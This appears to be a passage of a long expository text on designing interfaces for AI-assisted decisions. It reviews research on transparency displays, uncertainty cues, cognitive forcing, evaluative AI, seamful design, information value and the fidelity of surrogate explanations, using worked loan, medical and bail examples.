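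None of this requires the operator to see how the software calculates anything. The reasons at Level 2 can be facts about the tank, although they could also describe the algorithm. The levels specify what kind of information to show, but the designer still has to decide how much.

Joseph Mercado, Chen and colleagues tested the model in 2016. Participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles through a series of missions. For each mission, an agent recommended two plans and marked one as its first choice. Each participant used three versions of the display. One gave only the basic plan, another added the reasons, and the fullest also included projected outcomes and their uncertainty. In three of every eight missions, the agent's first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions.

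Participants performed better and trusted the agent more as the display gave them more information, without taking longer to decide or having a higher workload. The display was well suited to the errors in this experiment, because a person who knows the commander's intentions and can see what the agent considered has a good chance of noticing what it left out. The same display might be less helpful if the agent had considered the right facts but weighed them badly.

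Results from experiments in simulated nuclear control rooms were less consistent. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that transparency helped operators when automation controlled individual components. The benefits did not recur in a third experiment, when the automation took over the steps of a procedure. They conclude that designers should be cautious about applying the principle to automation that behaves more like an agent.

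The difference may arise because an operator can understand a pump controller from its current state and setting, but to supervise an automated procedure she has to remember which steps it has completed, know which come next and judge whether it still suits the situation. Showing the current step more clearly helps with only part of this work.

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviewed 17 experiments on agent transparency and found it beneficial overall, although results varied. People responded to an agent's proposals in some studies, supervised it in others, and only watched it in others, so an average across the studies gives a designer limited guidance about any one of these jobs. Van de Merwe later applied the idea to ships that avoid collisions automatically. His dissertation, *Agent Transparency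 and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, found effects on task performance and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next), but none on mental workload.

These results weaken the objection that more information must overload people. But specialists design the displays in such experiments and choose the information for a particular task. A screen that simply lists all the information the agent has could easily overload people.

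### When the sensors are wrong

An ecological display turns measurements into a picture of the plant, so a false measurement can produce a convincing but wrong picture. Vicente and Rasmussen recognised that operators might go on trusting it.

Experiments have been more reassuring than this suggests. Reising and Sanderson compared an ecological display with a conventional piping diagram, using either a minimal or a fuller set of instruments. People diagnosed failures best with the ecological display and the fuller set. A faulty sensor often makes the displayed quantities fail to balance, so the operator can see that something is wrong.

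This only works if the measurements are independent. Suppose the tank has no inflow meter, and the computer estimates the inflow by adding the outflow to the change in volume. The balance will then always appear perfect, because the computer used it to calculate the inflow. If the tank leaks 0.8 litres a second, the computer will report an inflow of 4.2 instead of 5. A designer who wants to show a constraint as a check has to pay for enough sensors to test it, and has to mark which values are estimates.

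The display also shows only what its designer included. A picture of the mass balance cannot show that the water is about to boil. To address this, Vicente and Rasmussen propose analysing the whole system, but a fault can make a quantity important even though nobody thought it worth measuring.

The Delft researchers also note that ecological displays are not intuitive and always need some training, and they chose participants who already knew theirs. *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* reports that applying ecological design outside industrial plants has led to several usability concerns and misconceptions about the method. Crowding is one practical difficulty, because in busy airspace the triangles overlap and a controller may struggle to tell which aircraft caused each one.

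### Decisions without a mass balance

The larger objection is that many decisions lack constraints like those of a tank. Conservation of mass applies in every chemical plant, and aircraft have known speeds and fixed rules for separation. Medicine has some similar relations. A nurse can compare the fluid a patient receives with the fluid he passes, but staff rarely measure the water he loses through his skin and breath. An ecological screen could show a patient's falling blood pressure, the lowest safe value and the expected effect of treatment, but it could not show what a sepsis score should be, because sepsis has no equation comparable to conservation of mass.

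A lending interface can show a few constraints. Suppose an applicant earns $3,000 a month, spends $2,400 and wants a loan with repayments of $800. She would be $200 short every month, and a loan officer can see this without any explanation of the credit model. But a lender mostly needs the model for applicants who can afford the repayments today. Whether they will still have a job in two years depends on causes that nobody can include in a calculation of income and spending.

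Hiring has even fewer known limits for an interface to show. The interface can show that a candidate for a driving job has no licence, which is a procedural limit, but no known scientific law connects a CV with how well someone will do the work. Any boundary the screen drew around "suitable" candidates would come from the model's own predictions or from the employer's past choices. It would look like a physical limit, but it could not serve as an independent check on the model.

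Open-ended text has the same difficulty. A patient's discharge summary must agree with the hospital record about drugs and doses, so an interface could highlight a dose that does not match. But many summaries would pass every check of this kind, including some that leave out a fact the next doctor needs.

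## The case for showing reasons to doubt the result

Few decisions have a check, such as a mass balance, that can expose a bad output, so users often have to judge the output themselves. Some researchers want the interface to give users reasons to doubt the output. The screen can show how uncertain the model is, what evidence counts against its answer, or where the system is known to be weak. It can also withhold the recommendation until the user has thought about the case.

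Researchers who favor showing reasons to doubt a result worry that people give up correct answers too easily. Chen and colleagues asked 108 people questions about planning meals for diabetes. Participants answered each question alone and then saw an AI system's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, people who had been right switched to a wrong answer in 94 of 203 cases.

*Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) describes a loan decision that can show how four such methods work. Ahmed, one of a bank's best customers, applies for a loan, and the bank's software recommends rejecting him. Nadia, the loan officer, reads the factors behind the recommendation and finds nothing odd. But the developers last updated the software in 2020, when an applicant could have only three active loans. New regulations in 2021 raised the limit to five, and Ahmed has four. If Nadia knew about the mismatch,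 she could send his application for manual review.

### Uncertainty displays

A model that chooses between possible answers usually calculates a score for each one. The designer turns the scores into something users can read, such as a percentage or a coloured light, and may add a warning when the top score is low. Users can then check the doubtful cases carefully and spend less time on the rest.

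If Nadia's screen showed "reject, 58% confident", she would have a reason to look at the file again. But if the software treats the three-loan limit as a fixed rule, it may reject Ahmed with 99% confidence, because nothing in its data contradicts the rule. An uncertainty display can only show uncertainty that the model can calculate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested a different kind of warning, which alerts users to unusual cases.

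The form of the display also matters. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, asked 104 people to play customer service staff and choose one of eight prepared replies to each of ten emails. A simulated AI system ranked the replies. One group saw the system's scores as decimals and the other saw traffic lights. For two emails, the system ranked the wrong reply first and the correct one second.

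| Scores of the first and second replies | Traffic lights | Correct answers with lights | Correct answers with decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 43 of 51 | 51 of 53 |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 45 of 51 | 35 of 53 |

For the first email, the red light may have put people off the correct reply. For the second, two yellow lights made the replies look equally good, while the decimals still showed which one scored higher. The paper is inconsistent about which email the first row describes, but people who saw decimals did better on both of the emails it could be. A designer who converts scores to colours therefore chooses which differences users will notice.

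The two groups reported similar workloads. But both saw some form of uncertainty, so the experiment didn't test whether either display is better than none. Earlier results are mixed. Markus and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Amy Rechkemmer and Ming Yin, in which showing the model's confidence as a percentage had little effect on how much people relied on the model when they also knew its overall accuracy.

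Chen and colleagues report a more favourable result. The 18 people who saw confidence levels answered significantly more accurately, although their reported trust did not change significantly. They had already answered each question twice before the confidence levels appeared, so the display may not be the only reason for their higher accuracy.

### Cognitive forcing

Even before they had AI systems, hospitals used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to make doctors stop and think before settling on a diagnosis. A form could also require a doctor to rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied this idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They argue that people rarely weigh each explanation and instead form a general rule about whether to follow the system. If they are right, a better explanation does little good unless something makes people think about it.

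The study tested three kinds of cognitive forcing. In the first, users saw the recommendation only if they clicked a button. In the second, they gave their own answer, then saw the recommendation and could change their minds. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the recommendation while a message claimed that the system was processing the image.

With the second design, Nadia would enter "approve" because she knows Ahmed's record, and the software would then recommend rejection. The disagreement would give her a reason to look further but no indication of where, because she would see the same explanation that had seemed unremarkable before.

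Participants saw pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one that tasted similar but contained less. They chose each ingredient from a list of about ten. A simulated system identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of meals. In the others, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the next most carbohydrate, which contained little.

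The researchers recruited 260 people online and analysed the answers of 199. Most of the other 61 were left out because they had repeatedly chosen ingredients that were not on the plate. Each person answered two blocks of 13 questions, with a different design in each block. Some designs showed the recommendation and its explanation immediately, with or without a confidence figure. The next table covers the meals the system got wrong.

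| Result | No system | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the ingredient the system suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
| Removed another wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |
| Got both choices right | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Over-reliance in choosing what to remove fell significantly, from 64% to 48%. For the full decision, which also included choosing the replacement, it fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance. People with cognitive forcing still did worse on these meals than people who had no system. Across all the meals, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy, and no forcing design did significantly better than the others.

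Buçinca and colleagues also report that people performed best when the advice was wrong if they were using the designs they liked and trusted least. This finding rests on correlations between ratings and performance. The average rating for "I would like to use this system frequently" was 3.78 out of 5 for the simple explanations and 3.62 for cognitive forcing, a difference that was not significant, though people found the forcing designs significantly more complex. A hospital or bank that chose software by asking staff which version they preferred might therefore buy the one that helped them catch fewer errors.

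### Asking for the user's answer before the advice

A newer experiment casts doubt on the best-known forcing design. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) returned to the task of predicting which students would drop out. It had about 300 participants, and the system was again wrong about four of 15 students. Half the participants saw the system's prediction at once, while the others had to give their own answer first.

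Answering before seeing the advice increased over-reliance. In the researchers' statistical model, it multiplied the odds of accepting wrong advice by about 1.6 (a log-odds coefficient of 0.46). If half the people who saw a piece of wrong advice immediately would accept it, about 61% of those who answered first would. Explanations did not significantly change over-reliance with either order.

Spillner and colleagues expected that careless participants in the answer-first group might stick to their first choice. Instead, people who had already spent time on a case seemed more open to the suggestion. Nobody tested that explanation directly. The stakes were imaginary, and with only four wrong predictions, an unusual student or two could have influenced the result.

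Earlier comparisons favoured answering first. The same paper describes one study in which veterinary radiologists agreed with the AI system less often when they had recorded their own reading first, and another in which people made better decisions when they answered first. A radiologist's first answer draws on years of training, while an online participant's may be only a guess. That could explain the difference in results, but the studies also varied in their tasks and measures. A bank that wants Nadia to answer first would need to test the design on loan officers.

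### Evidence for and against the user's own idea

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support*, Miller (2023) considers cognitive forcing an improvement but says it only delays the system's recommendation. The explanation that follows still supports only one answer. A user who disagrees learns why the system chose that answer but little about whether her own might be right.

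He proposes "evaluative AI", which works in roughly this order:

1. The system removes unlikely options without naming a favourite.
2. The user picks one of the remaining options to examine.
3. The system lists evidence for and against it.
4. The user examines other options in the same way and compares them.
5. The user decides.

Miller sketches a screen for diagnosing a mark on the skin. It starts with seven possible conditions and highlights three, including basal cell carcinoma, a form of skin cancer. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the screen lists the mark's colour, its position on the back, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for that diagnosis. It also lists the asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of colour as evidence against it.

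Miller bases this order on research into how experts decide. They tend to form an idea quickly and then look for facts that fit or contradict it. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did badly, but those who kept every possibility open did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions reached an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A system that recommends an answer gives its users the early conclusion but little help in finding evidence against it.

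To use the method for Ahmed's loan, Nadia would select "approve". The screen would list his long record with the bank in favour of approval and his four active loans against it. She would probably notice that the limit of three loans was out of date if the screen stated it, but she might not if the screen described his borrowing only as "high".

One way to calculate the strength of each item is a measure called the weight of evidence:

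weight of evidence = ln (probability of the fact if the hypothesis is true / probability of the fact if it is false)

Suppose 40% of borrowers who repay have banked there for ten years, compared with 10% of those who default. Ten years with the bank then has a weight of ln 4, or 1.39, in favour of repayment. If 30% of those who repay and 60% of those who default have four active loans, that fact has a weight of ln 0.5, or −0.69. Provided the two facts are independent within each group, Nadia can add the weights to get 0.69, which doubles the odds of repayment. Odds of 4 to 1 become 8 to 1, and the probability rises from 80% to 89%. The legal limit on loans is a rule and has no weight of this kind, so the screen would have to show it separately.

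Miller's paper is a proposal without an experiment. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) later tested a version that used weights of evidence. People who used it made more accurate decisions and relied less on the system than those who received a recommendation or only an explanation, but they rejected slightly more good advice than those who received a recommendation. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working version for images, with a web application that shows evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses. Other researchers have tried giving explanations for and against language models' answers.

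Miller admits that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too, and that his method is unlikely to reduce mental effort. He recommends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the user has time to explore. A difficult diagnosis or a large loan could fit that description, but a nurse's decisions about a list of sepsis alerts hardly do. The evidence also comes from a model, so an error in what the model learned can appear in both the evidence for a result and the evidence against it.

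### Seamful design

The fourth method, seamful design, shows users where a system no longer fits its surroundings when knowing this would help them. The idea comes from research on computers built into everyday places. Designers usually try to make such technology "seamless", so that people needn't think about how it works. A seamful design might include a map of Wi-Fi strength, so that people can avoid the corners of a building where the signal is weak.

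Ehsan and colleagues define a seam in an AI system as a mismatch between what its developers assumed and what happens where people use it. Ahmed's case contains one, because the developers assumed a limit of three loans and the law allows five. *PatchLens* (2026) observes that AI researchers have so far looked for seams in deployment problems like this one, not inside the model.

The design process has three steps. A team of developers and users first imagines a breakdown, such as the rejection of a good customer. The team then asks how it could cause that breakdown on purpose. Ehsan and colleagues borrowed this approach from a method that engineers use in fields such as nuclear power, because people find it easier to plan a failure than to predict one. The team goes through each stage of the system's life, from data collection to maintenance, and writes down each mismatch as an expectation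 and a reality. For Ahmed, the expectation is that the 2020 lending rules still apply, and the reality is that they changed in 2021.

Finally, the team decides which seams to show, keeping only those that help the user act on the recommendation, justify rejecting it or adapt it to another purpose. The notice about the loan limit qualifies because it gives Nadia grounds for a manual review.

Ehsan and colleagues tried the process with 43 AI practitioners and users, in sessions averaging 65 minutes. Participants found it helped them foresee harms and trace their causes. The researchers had given them sample breakdowns and seams to start from. Nobody measured whether a loan officer who saw the resulting notices made better decisions.

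Once the bank in Ahmed's case knows that the limit is wrong, it could correct the software instead of warning Nadia. A warning is still useful while the correction awaits testing and approval, or when the mismatch can't be fixed quickly, as when the model was trained on customers in another country. But somebody has to find the mismatch first. Ehsan and colleagues suggest repeating the process after launch, for example every quarter, but a new regulation could still go unnoticed for up to three months.

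*Sensible AI* (2022) suggests a version that depends less on foresight. When a doctor sees a predicted diagnosis, the system could prompt her to look at patients with similar data but different diagnoses. Nadia could likewise look at applicants who resembled Ahmed but got their loans. If several recent ones had four active loans, she might work out, before anyone wrote a notice, that the rule had changed.

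### When checking is worth the effort

All four methods rely on users to do some checking. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people decide whether to check by weighing the effort against the likely benefit, usually without realizing it. If they are right, over-reliance is a choice that designers can influence rather than a fixed human weakness.

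Suppose a system is wrong one time in five and a correct answer earns the user 50 cents. Even a perfect check gains the user only 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents on average, so a user who would pay more than 10 cents to avoid the effort will accept the advice without checking it. If a correct answer earns one cent, the gain is only 0.2 cents, and almost no check is worth the effort.

The researchers tested their account with mazes in five studies involving 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits was the real one, and a simulated AI system suggested an answer that was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

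The highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest, a 50-by-50 grid, because following a line is much easier than solving such a maze. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information but took more work to follow, and they worked no better than a suggestion alone. In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. Raising the bonus from one cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

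Vasconcelos and colleagues use this to explain why many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations. In those tasks, reading and checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task without help. Their account also fits cognitive forcing, which makes users do some of the work even if they would not have chosen to.

Mazes suit the theory unusually well, however, because a path through a wall proves the answer is wrong. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld took a stricter view in 2023, arguing that an explanation helps a person make a decision only if it lets that person verify the answer, no matter how clearly it describes the model's reasoning. They also argued that most tasks offer no easy way to verify an answer, whatever the explanation.

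The factors behind Ahmed's rejection fail this test. Nadia can read them all and still not know whether he will repay, and nobody can verify that until years later. But she can verify part of the reasoning. If the screen shows "maximum three active loans", she can look up the current limit in a minute. A doctor can likewise ask a patient whether a mark on the skin has bled. For decisions like these, Fok and Weld's claim is a reason to show the facts and rules that a user can check rather than more of the calculation.

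### What the extra thinking costs

Getting users to question a result takes time. In the student experiment, people who answered first took 16.4 minutes on average and the others took 13.8, a difference of about ten seconds per student. Fixed delays can add far more time. In Michigan, it takes 69 sepsis alerts to find one patient who will develop the condition within four hours. If staff had to wait 30 seconds at each alert, they would spend about 35 minutes waiting per true case.

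Buçinca and colleagues would therefore use forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, and Spillner and colleagues suggest asking for a first answer only when the model's confidence is low. That would save most of the time that forcing takes, but it would also leave out cases like Ahmed's, in which the software is confident because it doesn't contain the new rule.

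Fatigue is harder to assess, because these experiments were short. People spent about 15 minutes on the meals and 40 on the customer emails. They rated cognitive forcing no more difficult than simple explanations, but that doesn't show how a loan officer would feel about it after six months. Staff at Duke cancelled most of their old sepsis pop-ups, and users could start dismissing warnings about uncertainty too. Ehsan and colleagues try to prevent this by telling designers to treat the space for seams as scarce. Their filter limits the number of notices, but users may still stop noticing one that stays on the screen for months.

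A more sceptical user will also reject some good advice. In the meal experiment, when the system was right, people chose the correct ingredient to remove in about 72% of cases on average with simple explanations and 67% with cognitive forcing. Over 100 meals, forcing would have prevented about five mistakes when the system was wrong and added about four when it was right. That is hardly worthwhile if all mistakes are equally harmful, but it is worthwhile if accepting bad advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice. This could be true in medicine, where accepting bad advice might mean sending a patient with cancer home, while rejecting good advice might mean ordering an unnecessary test. A designer has to know how harmful each kind of mistake is before choosing how much doubt to encourage.

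Finally, the benefits may go mostly to people who enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with a questionnaire and split their participants in half by score. When the system was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% in the high-scoring half. In the other half, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change. The gap between the halves was smaller for the choice of ingredient to remove, where both improved significantly.

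People with a high need for cognition gained more from cognitive forcing but liked it less than simple explanations. Low scorers did not show this dislike, so Buçinca and colleagues suggest giving them stricter versions. To do this, an employer would have to test its staff's personalities, and staff might object if low scorers got slower screens. Making the check easier for everyone avoids that problem. On the largest mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues found no sign that the benefit of the highlighted path depended on need for cognition.

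## Choosing the critical parts without misleading the user

A check is easier when the screen shows only what the user needs for it, but someone has to work out what that is. Showing all of a small model avoids this problem. The other four views require a designer to choose what to show, and telling designers to pick the "critical" parts does not help them find those parts.

In decision theory, a detail is critical if knowing it could improve the decision enough to justify the attention it takes.

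### When a detail is worth showing

Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient for a serious illness. Treating a healthy patient costs 1, in whatever unit the hospital uses for harm, and failing to treat a sick one costs 4. If the risk of illness is p, the expected losses are:

treating: (1 − p) × 1

not treating: p × 4

The two expected losses are equal at p = 0.2, so the doctor should treat anyone whose risk is above 20%. The model gives this patient a risk of 40%. The expected loss is 0.6 if she treats the patient and 1.6 if she doesn't, so she treats.

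In half of the cases with this 40% score, however, the model has used an outdated test result and the true risk is 10%, while in the other half it is 70%. The average is still 40%, so a hospital that checked how often patients with this score were ill would find nothing wrong. A flag on the outdated results would change what the doctor does.

| What the doctor sees | True risk | Best decision | Expected loss |
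|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and a flag | 10% | Do not treat | 0.4 |
| 40% and no flag | 70% | Treat | 0.3 |

The average loss per patient falls from 0.6 to 0.35, so the flag is worth showing if reading it adds less than 0.25 to that loss.

Now suppose another detail splits the same patients into those with a risk of 35% and those with a risk of 45%. The doctor should treat both groups, so her average loss is still 0.6. The detail is true, and she might find it interesting, but it doesn't help her decide whom to treat.

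It could still matter for a different decision. If needless treatment counted as a loss of 2 and a missed illness as a loss of 3, the threshold would be 40%, and the doctor would treat only the patients at 45%. Her average loss would fall from 1.2 to 1.075. To identify the critical parts, a designer therefore has to know what the user is deciding and how harmful each mistake would be, as well as the model itself.

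The form of the display affects how much the doctor has to read. Suppose only one patient in ten has an outdated test. A flag that appears only for those patients reduces her loss from 0.9 to 0.4 each time she reads it, a gain of 0.5. If the screen instead showed the date of every test, she would read ten dates to find the one that mattered, and the average gain per reading would be only 0.05. If the effort of reading either item is equivalent to a loss of 0.1, the hospital should show the flag and leave out the dates.

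The rule works only for details whose effect somebody has estimated. Nobody at Ahmed's bank could have calculated the value of a note about the new loan limit before learning that the limit had changed. The rule also assumes that the doctor will respond correctly to what she reads, so its result is the most that showing a detail could gain.

### What the user has not already used

If the doctor ordered the outdated test herself, the flag may tell her nothing new. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, take account of this. They define the value of information as the increase in expected payoff for an ideal decision-maker, who knows how often each combination of facts and outcomes occurs and always makes the best choice. They then compare two such payoffs:

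additional value = best payoff using the person's decisions and the new information − best payoff using the person's decisions alone

If people use a fact, their decisions will vary with it. Researchers can therefore estimate which facts people used from records of their decisions and the outcomes, without asking them.

Guo and colleagues applied the measure to data from people who judged whether videos were deepfakes. Unaided judgements captured about 15% of the available value, and an AI system's predictions captured about 65%. Judgements made after seeing the predictions captured only about 30%. A flickering face was one sign that people could have used better, so an interface might point it out. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) had already suggested explanations that direct attention to information the AI system uses and people neglect.

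The researchers then tested such an explanation with 421 people, who estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, and revised their estimates after seeing a model's prediction. Everyone received six facts about each house, but the researchers labelled two of them, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so people could make little use of those two. One model used all six facts and another used only the four readable ones, with similar average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%.

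One group of participants saw only the model's prediction. A second also saw a SHAP list of how much each fact had moved the prediction, and a third saw that list with highlights on the facts that supplied information people had not used. With the six-fact model, people's error fell by 5.96 percentage points with the prediction alone, 5.88 with the plain list and 6.94 with the highlighted list. The plain list therefore didn't help, while the highlights added about one point. With the four-fact model, which had less to add, the highlighted list reduced error by only 5.31 points.

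A gain of one point is small for an experiment whose designers created the gap in people's knowledge, and Guo and colleagues call it a proof of concept. To work out what to highlight, a hospital would also need a record of decisions its doctors made without the model.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) offers a reason why ordinary explanations add so little. Software computes an explanation from the model's inputs and output, so the explanation can't add any information about the patient. An ideal reader who already had the inputs would gain nothing from it. An explanation can still help real people, who may miss information in a chest X-ray, but only by helping them use what they already have. A flag for an outdated test can do more if the doctor has no other way to see the date, because it gives her new information.

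Much of what people overlook is in written notes, which are harder to analyse than six facts about a house. *ComplLLM* (2026) fine-tunes language models to find overlooked information in text.

### What a fidelity score measures

When users need to know how a model works but it is too complex to show, a designer can run it on many cases and fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to its outputs. For yes-or-no outputs, researchers usually measure the surrogate's fidelity to the original as the share of cases in which the two models agree. For quantities, they use the average gap between the two models' outputs. Neither measure compares the outputs with the true answers, so a surrogate can match an inaccurate model perfectly.

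In *Incremental XAI*, Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) built surrogates for a random forest that predicted house prices in King County, Washington. The simplest surrogate multiplied each of four attributes (number of bathrooms, living area, quality grade and age) by a fixed amount and added the results. If a bathroom was worth $17,000, three bathrooms contributed $51,000.

This formula differed from the forest's prediction by $68,400 on average. The gap was $107,000 for houses with at least 2,500 square feet of living area and $54,300 for smaller ones. These averages imply that only about 27% of the houses were large, so the overall average mainly reflects the smaller ones. For someone buying a large house, the explanation would be much less faithful than the published score suggested.

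Overall accuracy can hide differences between groups in the same way. Bo and colleagues also fitted a single formula directly to heart disease records and divided the patients at age 58. The formula's overall accuracy was 70%, but it was right for about 80% of patients in the larger age group and 56% in the smaller one.

### One formula and its exceptions

A designer can raise fidelity by using a separate formula for large houses, but the user then has to remember two sets of numbers. Bo and colleagues instead teach a base formula for ordinary houses and show the formula for large houses as adjustments to it. An extra 1,000 square feet might add $95,000 to the price of an ordinary house. For a large house, the screen shows the same $95,000 plus an adjustment of $120,000.

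The algorithm chooses the formula and the adjustments to make this quantity as small as possible:

Σ (surrogate's estimate − model's prediction)² + λ × Σ |adjustment|

The first part penalises a poor match. The second, like the penalty that keeps a learned risk score short, pushes many of the adjustments to zero, which leaves less to remember.

The next table compares four surrogates by their average gap from the forest, in thousands of dollars.

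| Surrogate | All houses | Smaller houses | Large houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One formula | 68.4 | 54.3 | 107.0 |
| Two separate formulas | 48.5 | 35.1 | 85.1 |
| Base formula with adjustments | 53.8 | 41.3 | 87.7 |
| A new formula for each house | 32.4 | 26.9 | 47.0 |

The most faithful surrogate's numbers apply only to one house and others like it, so people learn little from them about the next house. Bo and colleagues tested this with 160 people, who each learned from one kind of surrogate and predicted the forest's output for 30 houses. When the explanation was hidden, people who had learned the single formula were off by $270,100 on average, compared with $172,600 across the other three groups. On large houses, people who had learned two formulas or a base with adjustments also did better than those shown a new formula each time.

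The adjustments also saved time. People who learned them or had the single formula took about 47 seconds per prediction, compared with about 56 for the other two groups.

The evidence that adjustments are easier to remember is weaker. People did not recall them significantly better than two separate formulas. Their clear advantage over the single formula was in recall of one number, the constant added to every estimate. Another 336 people failed the screening questions, and those who passed spent a median of 96 minutes on the study, so hospital staff with less patience or weaker arithmetic skills might do worse. Participants also made no decisions, so the study doesn't show whether predicting the forest's output better would help someone buying a house.

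For every house, the screen showed how far the surrogate's estimate was from the forest's. A buyer who sees a large gap can tell that the explanation fits her own case badly, which she couldn't tell from an average. An interface could also withhold the explanation when the gap is too large.

### Counting the effort of reading a chart

A model can be simplified with curves as well as formulas. A generalised additive model (GAM), such as the explainable boosting machine, has a curve for each input. The curves can show details that fixed amounts can't, such as the size at which extra rooms stop raising a price, but a dozen of them take a long time to read.

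Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, tried to measure this effort and balance it against accuracy. They count the sections of a curve between its peaks and troughs, so a line that rises, falls and rises again has three. Inputs with a steady effect can appear as straight-line graphs or as bars in a single chart. To weight these elements, they timed 305 people who were memorising charts about house prices. Their fitted equation for the logarithm of reading time implies roughly:

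load = sections of curve + 1.8 × straight-line graphs + 1.2 × bars

Twelve bars have a load of 14.4. Four bars and two curves of three sections each have a load of 10.8, so a chart with some curves can be easier to read than a plain list if it covers fewer inputs. The paper itself gives a bar's weight as 0.69, apparently relative to a straight-line graph instead of a section of curve.

The COGAM algorithm produces many versions of a chart. It removes the least informative inputs first, straightens the curves that are already closest to straight, and refits the model each time to minimise:

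Σ (true price − estimate)² + λ × total bending of the curves

The designer can then pick the most accurate chart that users have time to read. Because the algorithm fits these charts to true prices, a hospital or bank could use such a chart as its model, and what users see would then match the model exactly.

Abdul and colleagues tried four datasets. On two of them, some charts were about as accurate as the full GAM and about as easy to read as a short linear model. On a dataset on concrete strength, simpler charts were less accurate. After a further comparison with 398 people, they concluded that COGAM can improve either accuracy or cognitive load without worsening the other.

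For that comparison, they had chosen a chart that should show the method at its best. More than 1,800 people attempted the study, but it included only people who passed a test of reading graphs, and a hospital can't select its nurses this way. The timing data also give weak support for counting bends. With the number of graphs held constant, more sections were associated with shorter reading times, and most graphs in the test had a similar number of sections anyway. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues have since studied the effect of peaks and troughs more directly in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024).

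Designers also have to decide how far to compress written summaries. Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, tested an assistant that summarised people's own notes, either as a gist or in detail, as they gathered facts about two options. In two experiments with 54 people each, participants chose more accurately with the assistant than without it, especially when useful facts turned up unpredictably. The gist helped people combine what they had found more efficiently, while the detailed version led them to explore more. A doctor who is ready to decide may therefore want a different summary from a doctor who is still looking for a diagnosis.

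### Reasons that users expect to see

A designer can also ask people which of a model's reasons they consider relevant. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) took this approach with the task of judging whether a film review was positive. The software learned from a small sample of people's input which words they thought relevant, and used this to choose among the words that had influenced the model. The selected explanations showed promise in reducing over-reliance and improving decisions, though some of the benefit came from letting people contribute their own input.

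This method and the one Guo and colleagues propose can select opposite things. If a model rates a review as positive because it mentions a Friday, most people would call that word irrelevant, and a filter based on their preferences could remove it. Yet that word is the best evidence on the screen that the model has made a mistake. A doctor who saw only the reasons she expected might learn that a patient's fever had raised the sepsis score but not that an order for antibiotics had. Selecting by relevance makes an explanation easier to follow, but it is safe only if the screen still shows any unexpected reason that had a large effect on the output.

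### When a faithful surrogate hides the real reason

In *"How do I fool you?"*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) showed how much the choice of features in an explanation can mislead users. They started with a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then built surrogates that closely matched its outputs but replaced those features with more acceptable ones. People who knew the field trusted the biased model more when they saw these surrogates as explanations.

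Suppose a model refuses bail to everyone in group A and grants it to everyone else. Of 1,000 defendants, half belong to group A, and most of that group live in one district. A surrogate represents the model as refusing bail to people from that district.

| Defendants | Number | Model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, in the district | 475 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Group A, elsewhere | 25 | Refuse | Grant |
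| Others, in the district | 25 | Grant | Refuse |
| Others, elsewhere | 475 | Grant | Grant |

The surrogate agrees with the model in 950 of 1,000 cases, so its fidelity is 95%. But it leaves out group membership, which is the only thing the model uses. Averaging hides this omission by reducing the 50 disagreements to a small and apparently harmless error. Looking at those cases individually would reveal it, because the model treats neighbours differently according to their group.

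Raising fidelity does not solve the problem. If everyone in group A lived in the district and nobody else did, the surrogate would have 100% fidelity and still give the wrong reason. Lakkaraju and Bastani's surrogates concealed a dependence on race, whereas Rudin's point about COMPAS is that an explanation can suggest one that might not exist.

An auditor who can run the original model can test it better by changing a defendant's group, leaving everything else the same, and seeing whether the output changes. In the example it always does, regardless of the surrogate's explanation. A judge who sees only the surrogate can't run this test, and the explanation gives him no reason to ask for it.

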